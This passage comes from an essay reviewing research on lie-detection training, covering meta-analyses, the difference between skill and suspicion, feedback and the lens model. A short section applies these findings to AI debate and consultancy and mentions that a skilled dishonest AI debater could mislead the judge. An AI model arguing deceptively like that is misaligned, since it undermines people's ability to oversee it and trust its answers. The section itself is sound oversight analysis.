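| Taught voice and body cues | 0.28 | 10 |
| Combined several approaches | 0.34 | 9 |
| Lasted 5 to 20 minutes | −0.03 | 4 |
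| Lasted 21 to 60 minutes | 0.39 | 7 |
| Lasted 61 to 180 minutes | 0.49 | 3 |
| Written instructions only | 0.47 | 10 |
| Written instructions with a lecture or video | 0.44 | 11 |
| Lecture or video only | −0.07 | 7 |
| Judges knew the share of lies | 0.45 | 5 |
| Judges did not know it | 0.22 | 19 |

The most successful courses taught people to pay attention to what a speaker says. Many of them drew on criteria-based content analysis, a checklist of 19 features that psychologists developed for assessing testimony. It is based on the idea that someone describing a real event is more likely than someone inventing one to quote what people said, mention irrelevant details, correct themselves and admit that they have forgotten something. Other courses taught people to look for sights, sounds, places and times, which should be more common in memories of real events.

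In a 20-statement test, an effect of 0.65 corresponds to a gain of about seven percentage points in accuracy, and the 0.28 effect of training in voice and body cues corresponds to about three. When Hauch and colleagues separated voice from body cues, training in voice cues alone had almost no effect (0.03). This fits the evidence that most voice and body cues are even weaker than verbal ones.

The figure of 0.65 calls for some caution, however. In a second analysis that included all ten comparisons of verbal training with no training, the effect was 0.52. Excluding two outlying studies, one of which had the worst result of the ten, raised it to 0.73. The average with every study included is safer, and it corresponds to about six points.

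It is also hard to tell why the verbal courses worked, because they differed from the others in several ways. Five of the seven verbal studies taught signs of truthfulness, while the voice and body courses taught signs of lying. No study taught people to recognise truths by voice or body, so the verbal courses' advantage could come from the kind of cue or from looking for truths instead of lies. Four of the five studies that taught signs of truthfulness came from Sporer's group, which may have used test statements that suited the method. Research groups also differed in the statements they used. One always used statements about people's likes and attitudes, while another never asked anyone to lie about a personal experience.

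The results on training length have similar weaknesses. Courses of up to 20 minutes had no effect on average, and Hauch and colleagues recommend at least an hour. But only 14 studies reported training length, and only three of those, with 201 participants in total, used training that lasted more than an hour. The short courses may have failed because of their content rather than their length.

The poor results for lectures and videos are more surprising, since police are often trained this way. One suggested explanation is that people with written instructions can go at their own pace and reread anything they didn't understand. Three things that teachers usually think important had no reliable effect: practice examples (0.34 with them, 0.35 without), class size, and the presence of a trainer.

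Judges benefited more from training if they knew in advance what share of the statements were lies, which was usually half. Knowing this could stop them from believing nearly everyone. People seldom have this information outside a laboratory, so studies that withheld it may be a better guide to what a detective or a customs officer would gain. The effect in those studies was 0.22, or about two and a half points.

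Some researchers think laboratory experiments underestimate the benefit of training. Frank and Feeley argued that police deal with high-stakes lies, whereas most experiments use lies that hardly matter to the people telling them, who may therefore show no signs of fear. Studies of training in voice and body cues give this a little support. Training had no effect when senders had no particular reason to succeed (0.01 in five studies), but a moderate effect when they had an incentive such as a small payment (0.45 in four studies). In the only such study with highly motivated senders, training made people less accurate, but the study had just 20 participants. Across all kinds of training, senders' motivation did not reliably change the effect of training.

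Levine objects that the argument about stakes is often circular. If the expected cues don't appear, a supporter can conclude that the stakes were too low, without any other evidence that they were. To test the idea fairly, researchers would have to decide beforehand which stakes are high enough.

### Why the choice of speakers matters

Suppose a course teaches that liars speak slowly, and both liars in the test happen to speak slowly. The trained judges will do well. Recruiting a thousand more judges will make the result look more certain, but it won't show whether the cue works on other liars.

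Levine et al. argue that deception researchers generally make the mistake of recruiting many judges, who are nearly all alike, and few senders, who differ a great deal. In the experiment with almost 400 judgments per person, the standard deviation was 3 points between judges but 8 points between senders. Some senders look honest whatever they say, and others look shifty even when telling the truth.

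The paper used these data to simulate thousands of smaller experiments, each with 500 judgments but with different numbers of judges and senders. When 500 judges all assessed a single sender, average accuracy varied across the simulated experiments with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. When a single judge assessed 500 senders, the standard deviation was 3.2 points. The paper recommends collecting at least 500 judgments and avoiding very small numbers of either judges or senders. With 50 judges, it recommends at least 20 senders.

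Their simulations concern the accuracy of untrained people. A training experiment is partly protected from the problem because trained and untrained judges see the same senders, so a set of unusually good liars will lower both groups' scores. But the comparison can still mislead if the cues taught in the course happen to fit the senders in the test unusually well or badly. Levine's experiment, in which several cues pointed the wrong way, used only two senders. On the eight cues measured, lies and truths differed by at most d = 0.35, while the two senders differed by as much as d = 2.72, so judges who looked for those cues would mostly have learned which sender was speaking.

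This may be one reason training studies disagree. It can also lead a meta-analysis to give too much weight to the wrong studies. Hauch and colleagues followed the usual practice of giving more weight to studies with more participants, meaning more judges. A study with 300 judges and two senders would therefore count for more than one with 60 judges and 40 senders, even though it provides much less evidence about whether the training would help people judge other senders.

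### Experiments since 2011

Hauch and colleagues last searched for studies in February 2011, so their average excludes later experiments. In one of these, Matsumoto et al. (2012) taught people a combination of verbal and nonverbal signs and tested them before and after. Their accuracy improved for both truths and lies. In further analysis, it improved when speakers were talking about a staged crime, but not when they were giving opinions. The paper is distributed by Humintell, a company that sells this kind of training.

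Several later experiments tested training in facial expressions. According to the psychologist Paul Ekman, liars briefly reveal emotions they are trying to hide, in micro-expressions that last less than half a second. His Micro Expression Training Tool is a computer course that teaches people to recognise them. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool* (2019), randomly assigned 90 people to this course, a bogus course or no training. Each person then judged five videos, and those who had taken the real course did no better than the others. This is weak evidence against the course because the test was so short. With only five videos per person and about 30 people in each group, two equally able groups would often differ by five points or more by chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of four points.

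In a more informative test, Zloteanu and colleagues trained 39 people with Ekman's course and a companion course on subtler expressions, gave 38 people a bogus course and left 29 untrained. Everyone judged 40 videos. In half of them, people described real or invented holidays. In the other half, people described a film they had just watched, either truthfully or as if they had seen a very different one. Across all the videos, the trained group was right 49% of the time, the bogus-course group 52% and the untrained group 50%. A gain of one or two points could have gone undetected, but a gain of four is hard to reconcile with these figures. In a separate study of 41 people, the same researchers found that those who were naturally better at recognising facial expressions were no better at detecting lies.

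Training may fail because people don't learn the cues, or because the cues they learn don't help. Stanley and Webster measured both in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* (2019). The participants were 148 people aged 60 to 87, chosen because older adults are frequent targets of fraud and tend to be worse than young adults at detecting lies. One group spent 75 minutes on Ekman's course, a second spent the same time learning verbal cues, and a third did puzzles and answered questionnaires. Everyone judged ten videos before the session and ten after it. In the videos, people gave real or false opinions on subjects such as euthanasia.

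Both courses succeeded in teaching their cues. Scores for recognising facial expressions rose from 39% to 52%, and scores for sorting verbal cues rose from 46% to 78%. Yet neither group became better at detecting lies. The verbal group's accuracy didn't change significantly, although its members said they now paid more attention to details and less to eye movements. The facial group's accuracy fell from 64% to 52%, while the accuracy of the people who had done puzzles rose from 51% to 58%.

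Despite random assignment, the facial group happened to start well ahead of the others, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second test whatever people do in between, so this result does not show that the facial course did harm. The scores were also unreliable because Stanley and Webster counted only the videos with clear cues, which could be as few as four in a set. The untrained group improved by seven points. If those people had taken a course and the study had lacked a control group, the course would have appeared to cause that gain.

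The most promising approach, training in verbal content, also failed in a more recent experiment. *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* (2024) describes a course on a single cue, the number of complications in an account. A complication is anything that makes a situation more difficult than it needed to be, such as dropping your lunch and having to queue for another. Earlier research had found more complications in true accounts, perhaps because liars prefer to keep their stories simple. The researchers taught 38 people to find complications, using examples and 12 practice texts, and compared them with 49 untrained people. Everyone judged ten transcripts of people describing a memorable event they had either experienced or made up.

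The average d′ was zero, no better than guessing, and training made no difference. The trained group had found 67% of the complications in a practice test, but they found only 29% in the real transcripts and often marked things that were not complications. They still reported that they understood the idea and that it had made them more accurate. The researchers suspect that the course was too short, since their own assistants need several sessions to learn the task. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a four-point gain. It still shows that even a simple verbal cue can be hard to apply to ordinary speech, and that teachers can't rely on trainees to notice when they are failing.

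People hold mistaken beliefs about the signs of lying that a course could correct. In an experiment that included no training, Bogaard and colleagues first asked judges how each of 17 verbal cues was related to lying. On average, the judges were right about five or six. Most thought, for example, that liars correct themselves more often than honest people, but research suggests that they do so less often.

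People with more accurate beliefs about the cues to lying were not noticeably better judges, which suggests that wrong beliefs are not the main obstacle. They rated true statements as slightly more credible than other people did, but the correlation was .14, which means their knowledge accounted for about 2% of the differences in those ratings. Their knowledge had no detectable relationship with how credible they found the lies. When they had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", it was not significantly related to their accuracy on either kind of statement. People who already know the right cues may not think to use them, and a good course could teach them to. But a course that only corrects wrong beliefs will probably achieve very little.

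## Whether training adds skill or only suspicion

Lie-detection training raises overall accuracy by about four percentage points on average, but critics such as Levine suspect that it mainly teaches people to answer "lie" more often. They are partly right, since training makes people more suspicious in many experiments. But suspicion can't explain the average gain, because in a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, someone who answers "lie" more often loses about as many correct answers on the truths as they gain on the lies.

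### Lies and truths counted separately

Only 11 of the 30 studies that Hauch and colleagues combined reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. In those studies, which had 1,274 judges, training raised accuracy on lies by g = 0.42. It raised accuracy on truths by g = 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The average for truths combines very different results. Accuracy in judging truths rose significantly in six studies, fell significantly in three and did not clearly change in the other two. The results depended heavily on what people were taught to look for.

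| What the course taught | Number of studies | Effect on lie accuracy (g) | Effect on truth accuracy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of lying | 6 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Signs of truthfulness | 4 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Suspicion raises lie accuracy at the expense of truth accuracy, while skill raises both. The average of a course's effects on lie and truth accuracy roughly measures the change in skill, and half the difference between them roughly measures the shift in bias. By these measures, both kinds of course seem to have changed skill as well as bias. Courses on the signs of lying added about 0.25 of skill and moved judges 0.30 towards "lie". Courses on the signs of truthfulness added about 0.5 of skill and moved judges 0.27 towards "truth".

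Hauch and colleagues warn that the large gain on truths could come from trainees becoming more inclined to judge statements true. Some of it probably does, but that alone would have lowered accuracy on lies, which rose slightly. The more serious problem is that there were only four such studies and all taught verbal content cues, which alone may explain the gain.

The pattern has exceptions. Santarcangelo, Cribbie and Ebesu Hubbard (2004) taught people visual, vocal or verbal content cues to deception. Those who learned verbal content cues were the most accurate overall and judged true statements more accurately than untrained people did. The groups did not differ significantly on lies. Training in lie detection can apparently help people recognise honest statements, perhaps because they notice that the signs of lying are missing.

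### How much of the change is skill

Levine reports percentages from an earlier review that can be used to calculate the change in skill and bias more directly. Training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% and lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. He does not name the review, but it is probably Frank and Feeley's, because he says elsewhere in the article that they found improvement only for lies, and Driskell did not analyse lies and truths separately.

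| | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | Percentage correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% | 42% | 53.5% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Trained | 55% | 44% | 55.5% | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Discrimination (d′) rose by 0.10 and response bias (c) fell by 0.10, but the two changes did not contribute equally to the number of lies caught. The formulas for d′ and c can be rearranged to give:

z(lie accuracy) = d′/2 − c

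z(truth accuracy) = d′/2 + c

Most of the change in trained judges' accuracy came from bias, but some came from skill. A change in c (bias) counts in full towards lie accuracy, while only half of any change in d′ (discrimination) does. Trained judges caught six more lies in every hundred, about two because they discriminated better and four because they were readier to say "lie". On true statements, that readiness led to about four more errors in every hundred, while better discrimination prevented two.

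These values are approximate because they come from group averages. When some judges are trusting and others suspicious, pooling their answers makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical individual. The percentages also imply an overall gain of only two points, while Levine reports a four-point gain in Frank and Feeley's review. The two figures probably differ because some studies reported only overall accuracy. If judges with no bias improved from 54% to 58%, their d′ would double, from about 0.20 to 0.40. The calculation may therefore understate how much training improved skill.

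Levine says that evidence like this could mean training only makes judges more cynical. But in these figures, trained judges answered "lie" 49.5% of the time and untrained judges 45.5%. If half the statements were lies, as they usually are in such tests, trained judges had lost their truth bias without becoming too suspicious.

If the untrained judges in the table had lost that bias completely but kept a d′ of 0.18, their percentage correct would have risen by less than a tenth of a point. Suspicion therefore can't explain the average gain of about four points in training experiments. That gain must come from better discrimination, or from something that makes discrimination look better than it is, such as missing studies or a course that suits the test.

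### When suspicion pays

Outside the laboratory, the share of lies is rarely half, and then bias matters a great deal. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes a simple formula that he developed with Hee Sun Park:

overall accuracy = (truth accuracy × share of truths) + (lie accuracy × share of lies)

With the percentages above, trained and untrained judges are equally accurate when a quarter of all statements are lies. Training raises accuracy when lies are more common than that and lowers it when they are rarer. If 50 of every 1,000 statements were lies, trained judges would catch three more lies than untrained judges but wrongly doubt 19 more honest statements. Their overall accuracy would be 56.0%, compared with 57.6% for untrained judges.

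Levine argues that most people lie infrequently and that a few prolific liars tell most lies. If so, a course that improves scores in an experiment could make people worse at judging their friends and colleagues. A fraud investigator, who may hear far more lies, could benefit from the same course.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are seldom equally serious. A customs officer may be happy to search several honest travellers to find one smuggler, whereas a court should be much more reluctant to disbelieve an honest defendant. But an employer who only wants staff to be more suspicious could probably just tell them to doubt people more, instead of paying for a course in cues.

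### Courses with nothing useful to teach

A course can change how often people say "lie" even when it teaches cues that don't separate lies from truths. Masip, Alonso and colleagues (2009), in *Training to detect what?*, ran two experiments with courses built on such cues. One group took a course supposedly about detecting lies, another took one supposedly about detecting honesty, and a third took no course. All three groups judged statements before and after.

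People taught to "detect lies" called more statements lies, people taught to "detect honesty" called fewer statements lies, and the untrained group did not change. The stated purpose of the course was enough to shift the judges' bias. Masip and colleagues suggest that people taught to look for signs of lying neglect signs of honesty. If they are right, a course that teaches both might avoid this bias.

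Both courses also made people more confident, even though they had learned nothing that could justify it. This is worrying for anyone who uses a judge's confidence as a guide.

In 2005, Levine and four colleagues asked whether merely taking a course improves accuracy, perhaps because people then listen more critically. They compared people who learned supposedly valid cues, people who learned useless ones (placebo training) and people who took no course.

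In the first experiment, the valid course taught four behaviours that earlier research had linked to lying, and the placebo course taught four that research had found unrelated to it. The placebo group did better than the untrained group, and the group with valid training did worst. In a second experiment, the placebo group's advantage disappeared.

The researchers then examined the recordings, which had only two speakers, each telling four truths and four lies. Three of the four "valid" cues differed significantly between the lies and the truths, but the speakers showed these supposed signs of lying more clearly when they were telling the truth. The training therefore led people who followed it to the wrong answers.

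For the final experiment, the researchers rewrote the valid training to fit the recordings. Untrained judges were now right 50% of the time, those given placebo training 56% and those given valid training 58%. Both trained groups said "lie" considerably more often than the untrained group (d = 0.81), and accuracy improved only on lies.

The researchers would have credited the course with a gain of eight points if they had not included a placebo group. The comparison with that group let them attribute only two points to the cues, even though the course had taught people about the same recordings they would be tested on. This is a strong reason to include a placebo group in training experiments, but few researchers have done so.

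The placebo group's improvement is harder to explain. Suspicion would have led the group to misjudge about as many additional truths as it caught additional lies, leaving its accuracy near 50%. Critical listening or chance may be responsible. Across five experiments with useless courses or false feedback, three of them from this series, Hauch and colleagues found an average effect of 0.15, which was not statistically significant. Without the final experiment, the average was 0.03. A useless course therefore doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and the placebo effect probably can't account for all of the average gain from training.

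### Suspicion among the police

In 2002, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin, two psychologists who study police interviewing, used signal detection measures to reanalyse earlier experiments on professional experience and training. Neither experience (four studies) nor training (two studies) improved people's ability to tell lies from truths. Both were associated with a greater tendency to say "lie", which Meissner and Kassin called investigator bias.

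Two training studies are little evidence, and the evidence on experience is mixed. Other researchers have found no such bias, though Meissner and Kassin's finding could still be true of the courses and officers in their analysis.

Alonso, Masip and colleagues (2009), in *El Entrenamiento de los Policías Para Detectar Mentiras* ("Training police officers to detect lies"), argue that officers have the same mistaken beliefs about lying as everyone else and judge just as poorly. They also argue that the courses researchers have tested barely raise accuracy and make people more likely to judge that someone is lying, because the courses concentrate on deception. This is not independent support for *Training to detect what?*, since the same four researchers wrote both.

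Police officers may also have a good reason to be suspicious. They probably hear more lies than most people, and someone who is unsure should lean towards whichever answer is more often correct. But an officer may carry this habit into an interview with a witness or an innocent suspect. Teaching officers to look for signs of honesty could help correct the habit, as Masip and colleagues propose, but it wouldn't by itself make them better at telling who is lying.

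### Whether there are stable cues to learn

The reversed cues in the 2005 recordings fit Levine's view that signs of lying vary by person and occasion. Some behaviours differed by as much as d = 0.84 between two truthful statements by the same speaker, but none differed by more than d = 0.35 between lies and truths. Any change a judge noticed in a speaker's behaviour would therefore usually have been unrelated to honesty.

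Levine also points out that cues tend to look weaker as evidence accumulates. A 1981 review estimated the difference in voice pitch between liars and honest people at d = 2.26, but a 2003 review estimated it at 0.21. The estimate for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. In the 2003 review, the cues that researchers had studied most often had the smallest effects.

This decline doesn't prove that cues vary between people. Estimates of a small but stable difference could shrink in the same way, because early estimates come from few studies and journals are more likely to publish striking results. The reversals within Levine's recordings are better evidence of instability, though they come from only two speakers.

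The main evidence on the other side comes from *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014), a meta-analysis that Levine's 2018 article discusses at length. It covers 144 samples in which researchers had used a statistical formula to combine two or more cues, with over 9,000 speakers and 26,866 statements. The average correlation between the formulas' predictions and whether people were actually lying was .52, much stronger than the typical correlation for a single cue.

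Hartwig and Bond allowed for overfitting by estimating how well the formulas would do on new statements. The correlation fell to .42, which corresponds to 68% correct. Levine's article equates 68% with .52, but the same conversion gives about 73% for .52. The 68% figure already includes a correction for overfitting, so it is more robust than his criticism suggests.

Other results count against overfitting as the whole explanation. Overfitting should be worst in studies with many cues and few speakers, but Hartwig and Bond found that neither the number of cues nor the number of speakers was reliably related to how well the formulas worked. Published and unpublished studies also gave similar results.

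The correction estimates only how well a formula would perform on more statements of the same kind, such as more students denying the same staged theft. It doesn't estimate how well a formula built on those denials would perform on customers making insurance claims. Cues could therefore be useful within each setting, as Hartwig and Bond argue, without carrying over between settings, as Levine argues.

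Hartwig and Bond also tested the idea that cues become clearer when more is at stake, which supporters of training often use to explain disappointing experiments. In 16 samples, the speakers were highly motivated, and most of those who lied were covering up a crime. The correlation was .55 in these samples and .54 in samples where speakers had no special motivation. Lies accompanied by strong emotion were not significantly easier to detect either. Serious lies might still involve different cues from trivial ones, and if so, training on trivial lies would prepare people poorly for police work.

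The 68% figure suggests that people's statements contain more information than untrained judges use. In signal detection terms, the formulas separated lies from truths by about 0.93 standard deviations (d′), compared with an average of 0.24 for untrained judges. But Hartwig and Bond warn that human judges have a harder task. To build a formula, researchers need a large set of statements made in similar circumstances and already labeled as lies or truths, which a detective hearing an alibi for the first time doesn't have.

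The same two researchers concluded in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that the cues are weak. They expect lie detection to improve more by increasing the differences between how liars and honest people behave than by teaching judges which cues are valid. The last of the 2005 experiments fits this conclusion, since its judges were right only 58% of the time even after learning cues chosen for the exact recordings in the test.

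Cue training seems most promising for people who repeatedly hear the same kind of statement, such as insurance staff who ask every claimant the same questions. A general course on detecting lies is much less promising. An insurer could use claims with known outcomes to find out which cues work, check those cues on further claims, and only then teach them to staff.

### When one of two speakers is wrong

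In an AI debate, two systems defend opposing answers and exactly one answer is right. General suspicion cannot help the judge, because a judge who trusts both debaters less still has to pick one, and the choice depends on which seems more trustworthy.

Signal detection theory gives a formula for this choice. Suppose each speaker leaves the judge with an impression of how much they resemble a liar, and the judge picks the one who resembles a liar less. On average, the two impressions differ by d′. Each varies with a standard deviation of 1, so if they vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right whenever the difference points the correct way, which gives:

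proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ reverses the z function, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Response bias doesn't appear in the formula because adding the same amount of suspicion to both impressions doesn't change the difference between them.

Given the d′ values calculated from Levine's percentages, an untrained judge choosing between two speakers would be right about 55% of the time (d′ = 0.18) and a trained judge about 58% (d′ = 0.28). The shift in bias, which produced most of the extra lies caught, contributes nothing to this gain. With the two invented courses from the first section, the judge would stay at 56% after course A, which added only suspicion, but reach 65% after course B, which added skill.

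These numbers are only an illustration, because they come from people judging whether strangers were lying, mostly in short recordings, while a debate judge would be weighing arguments. Debaters also answer each other, so the judge's impressions of them are not independent. A good rebuttal can make one side look better and the other worse, which would make the choice easier than the formula implies, though a skilled but dishonest debater could make it harder.

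In consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer, the effect of suspicion depends on how often the system is wrong. If experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time, a more suspicious judge will reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and the judge's overall score will barely change. If the system is usually right, as a useful adviser should be, the same judge will do worse than a trusting one. A course that made judges more suspicious could therefore make consultancy look better or worse while leaving debate results unchanged.

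Researchers could use the two-speaker format to test training. Trainees would be given pairs of statements, one a lie and the other truthful, and asked to pick the lie. A course that taught only suspicion would not improve their accuracy.

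## What judges learn from being told whether they were right

The value of teaching judges cues to deception depends on which cues are taught. Outcome feedback tells judges only whether each judgment was correct, so nobody has to choose the cues in advance. Over many statements, judges might learn whatever separates lies from truths in that setting, including signs no researcher has thought of. This would be an advantage if useful cues differ from one setting to another.

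In experiments, telling judges only whether they were right has improved their lie detection very little, and perhaps not at all. Lies differ so slightly from truths that judges can learn little about which signs to trust from feedback on a few dozen judgments.

### Experiments with feedback alone

Hauch and colleagues found four experiments that compared judges who received accurate feedback with judges who received none. Across 712 people, the average effect was g = 0.19, or about two percentage points in a test of 20 statements. One experiment had a much larger effect (0.69) than the others. Without it, the average was 0.06, or less than one percentage point, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.25, the top of which is under three points.

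The large effect came from *Learning to detect deception from three communication channels* (Zuckerman, Koestner and Colella, 1985). The researchers played a videotape of truthful and deceptive messages. Some people saw only the speakers' faces, some heard only their speech, and some had both. In all three conditions, people who received feedback were more accurate than people who didn't. Their lead grew during the test when they could hear the speech, as expected if they were gradually learning, but not when they saw only faces. Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that the face offers too few cues. People who received feedback on faces alone must have gained their advantage in some other way, perhaps by paying closer attention because someone was marking their answers.

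This is the best evidence that people can learn something about lies just from being told whether their judgments were right. But it comes from one experiment with one videotape, so the participants may have learned about those speakers rather than about liars in general.

Porter, McCabe and colleagues (2007) separated the information in feedback from the experience of receiving it by randomly assigning 151 students to accurate feedback, false feedback or none (*Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?*). They also varied how much the students wanted to succeed. The researchers offered some students money and told them that only a few people are particularly good at catching liars, according to *Detecting deception* (2007), a Dalhousie University news report on the study. Each student judged videotapes of 12 people describing a stressful personal experience, which half the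 speakers had made up.

Feedback made no overall difference to accuracy, but motivation did. The highly motivated students were right 46% of the time, worse than guessing, while the others were right 60% of the time, yet the motivated students were more confident. They caught fewer lies and disbelieved more honest speakers, so they were worse at telling lies from truth, not just more suspicious.

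Accurate and false feedback both reduced the harm done by high motivation, so the benefit probably didn't come from learning cues. Michael Woodworth, one of the researchers, thinks any feedback made people reflect on their decisions. The benefit appeared only among highly motivated people, although Dalhousie University presents feedback as a way for lie catchers in general to improve.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from accurate feedback. With 12 statements per person and about 50 people in each feedback condition, it had a good chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was about eight points or more.

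An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers looks far more encouraging. In *Truth, Lies, and Videotape* (Porter, Woodworth and Birt, 2000), 32 Canadian parole officers judged videotaped speakers before and after lie-detection training, and 20 of them returned for a second day five weeks later. Their accuracy rose from 40% to 77%. Three groups of students judged the same 24 videos. One group received feedback after each judgment, another received feedback and information about cues, and a control group received neither. Both feedback groups became significantly more accurate than the control group.

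However, the control group started no better than chance and reached 62.5% by the final set of videos, so at least a dozen points of the officers' gain could have happened without training. The officers judged only six videos at each stage, and some sets may have been easier than others. In Hauch and colleagues' comparison of changes from before to after training, this study had the most negative result of the six experiments (−1.11), so the conclusion seems to depend heavily on which judgments one compares.

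Another experiment, *Seeing the Lies*, varied the instructions and the type of feedback people received while judging videos. Neither significantly improved their accuracy.

### Feedback combined with instruction

Feedback might work better if judges already know what to look for. Hauch and colleagues found only three experiments, with 488 judges in total, that both taught voice or body cues and gave feedback. The effects were 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50, all larger than the average effect of feedback alone (0.19), but they differed so much that Hauch and colleagues did not average them.

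Fiedler and Walka (1993) found the largest effect, in *Training Lie-Detectors to Use Nonverbal Cues Instead of Global Heuristics*. They asked people to judge 40 true and false reports of minor delinquency. One group relied on intuition, a second received detailed instructions about valid nonverbal cues, and a third received the same instructions plus outcome feedback. Without instruction, people judged the reports by their content. For example, they were more suspicious of claims about actions, which someone could in principle disprove, than of unfalsifiable claims about feelings. People who had learned the nonverbal cues changed their strategy and became more accurate.

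The feedback may have added little. For this experiment, Hauch and colleagues calculated an effect of 1.36 for instruction alone and 1.50 for instruction with feedback. If luck accounts for most of the differences between judges in a 40-statement test, these effects represent gains of about 11 and 12 percentage points, so feedback added about one point. Instruction alone was several times as effective as voice and body training usually is, probably because the cues suited these recordings unusually well.

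The experiment had no group that received feedback without instruction, so it can't show whether people would have found the same cues from feedback alone. Outcome feedback would have to work this way in a setting where nobody knows the cues.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps show how much judges could gain by learning better cues. Brunswik thought that people perceive many facts indirectly, through uncertain cues, as if through a lens. In lie detection, the speaker's honesty is on one side of the lens and the judge's answer is on the other.

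To apply the model, researchers measure cues such as detail, plausibility and hesitation in a set of statements. They find the weighted combination of cues that best predicts which statements are lies, and then the combination that best predicts which statements the judge calls lies. If the judge is suspicious of anyone who hesitates, hesitation will have a large weight in the second combination, even if it is unrelated to lying.

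Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two formulas to the judge's accuracy:

achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The terms are all correlations:

- Achievement is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth.
- Re, or predictability, measures how well the best combination of cues predicts which statements are lies. It depends on the speakers and on which cues the researchers measured.
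- Rs, or consistency, measures how well a combination of cues predicts the judge's answers. It is high if the judge gives the same cues the same weight every time.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge relies on the cues that really distinguish lies, in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is above zero if, for example, the judge has noticed a genuine sign of lying that the researchers didn't measure.

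Suppose C is 0, Re is 0.3 and Rs is 0.7. A judge who relies on a mixture of good and bad cues, with a G of 0.5, has an achievement of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105. If feedback taught this judge exactly the right cues, G would rise to 1 and achievement would double to 0.21. When half the statements are lies and the judge says "lie" half the time, the percentage correct is 50 plus 50 times achievement, so the judge would improve from about 55% to about 60%.

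In this example, learning which cues to use could add at most five points. Applying those cues with perfect consistency would raise achievement to 0.3, or 65% correct. Feedback to the judge can't raise accuracy any further, because it doesn't change how the speakers behave.

### Weak cues or wrong beliefs

Psychologists have offered two explanations for poor lie detection. People may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be too few good cues to rely on. Feedback could correct the first problem but not the second.

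*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* used the lens model to compare these explanations. In 59 samples of speakers, combinations of cues had an average correlation of .36 with lying. In 30 samples, combinations of cues had an average correlation of .63 with judges' answers. The typical correlation between judges' answers and the truth was .21. Assuming that C is zero, these figures imply that

G = .21 / (.36 × .63) ≈ .93.

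By this estimate, judges already rely on almost the right cues. The comparison with tasks such as predicting the weather or a job candidate's success is striking.

| | Lie detection | Average of 259 judgment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | .21 | .55 |
| Predictability (Re) | .36 | .79 |
| Consistency (Rs) | .63 | .80 |
| Matching (G) | .93 | .81 |

The averages in the right-hand column come from Karelaia and Hogarth, who combined 78 papers. People judging whether someone is lying match their cues to the task better than people usually do, but the cues are much less informative.

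This seems to conflict with surveys in which people name the wrong signs. In one survey of 58 countries, averted eyes were the most common answer in 51. But people's stated beliefs don't predict well how they judge. Across the studies in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, the correlation between eye contact and being judged a liar was −.15, weaker than for most cues. Judges were more influenced by whether a speaker seemed incompetent (.59), whether the account seemed inconsistent (.49) and whether it was plausible (−.47). The researchers found no cue, out of 57, that people reliably read in the wrong direction.

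The equation can also show what different improvements would be worth.

| Change | Achievement |
|---|---|
| None | .21 |
| Judges rely on exactly the right cues (G = 1) | .23 |
| Judges apply their present cues with perfect consistency (Rs = 1) | .33 |
| Both | .36 |
| Cues become as informative as in other tasks (Re = .79) | .46 |

Better knowledge of cues would add very little. Greater consistency could add more, although the .33 is an upper limit. Some of the apparent inconsistency may be judges responding sensibly to things the researchers didn't measure.

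The estimate of .93 is uncertain because the researchers inferred it from separate groups of studies and had to assume that C was zero. In other kinds of judgment, C averages between about .02 and .06, which would put G between .73 and .86. Hartwig and Bond's larger analysis from 2014, which estimated predictability at .42, would lower G to .79. But on each of these estimates, perfect knowledge of cues would raise achievement from .21 to at most about .27.

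The correlations also don't convert directly into an individual's score. Someone who is right 54% of the time has an achievement of only about .08. The published correlation is higher, probably because studies average over many judgments, which removes some of the random variation. Individual judges may therefore be even less consistent than the table implies.

Averages can hide settings where people do rely on the wrong cues. In 25 samples, researchers measured both the signs of lying and the signs judges used for the same speakers. The correlation between the two sets was positive in 22 samples but ranged from −.68 to .97. Judges were more accurate where it was higher. Feedback can help most where intuition is misleading, but the judge would still need enough cases to discover the mistake.

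### How many scored cases a judge needs

Suppose a judge wants to find out whether liars give fewer details, and the true difference is d = 0.3. After each statement, the judge notes how detailed it was and learns whether it was a lie. Researchers often plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. By that standard, the number of statements needed, half of them lies, is roughly

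4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d².

This gives about 350 statements for d = 0.3 and about 785 for d = 0.2. People in training studies judged about 20 on average, which would be enough to identify a cue reliably only if its effect were about d = 1.25.

A judge can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback on twenty cases. In a set of ten lies and ten truths, a useless cue will differ between the two by at least 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, just by chance. A cue with a true difference of 0.3 will point the wrong way in about a quarter of such sets. A judge who watches several cues will often find one that seems to work but doesn't.

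People can change their habits before they have the proof a researcher would require, and giving a promising cue slightly more weight may improve their judgments sooner. But in other ways the calculation makes learning look easier than it is, because it assumes that the judge measures the cue accurately, remembers every case and thinks about only one cue at a time.

Judges can learn some things from outcomes faster. After 20 answers, a judge who trusts nearly everyone will have noticed that lies are common in the test and may start to say "lie" more often. This would reduce truth bias but wouldn't improve discrimination.

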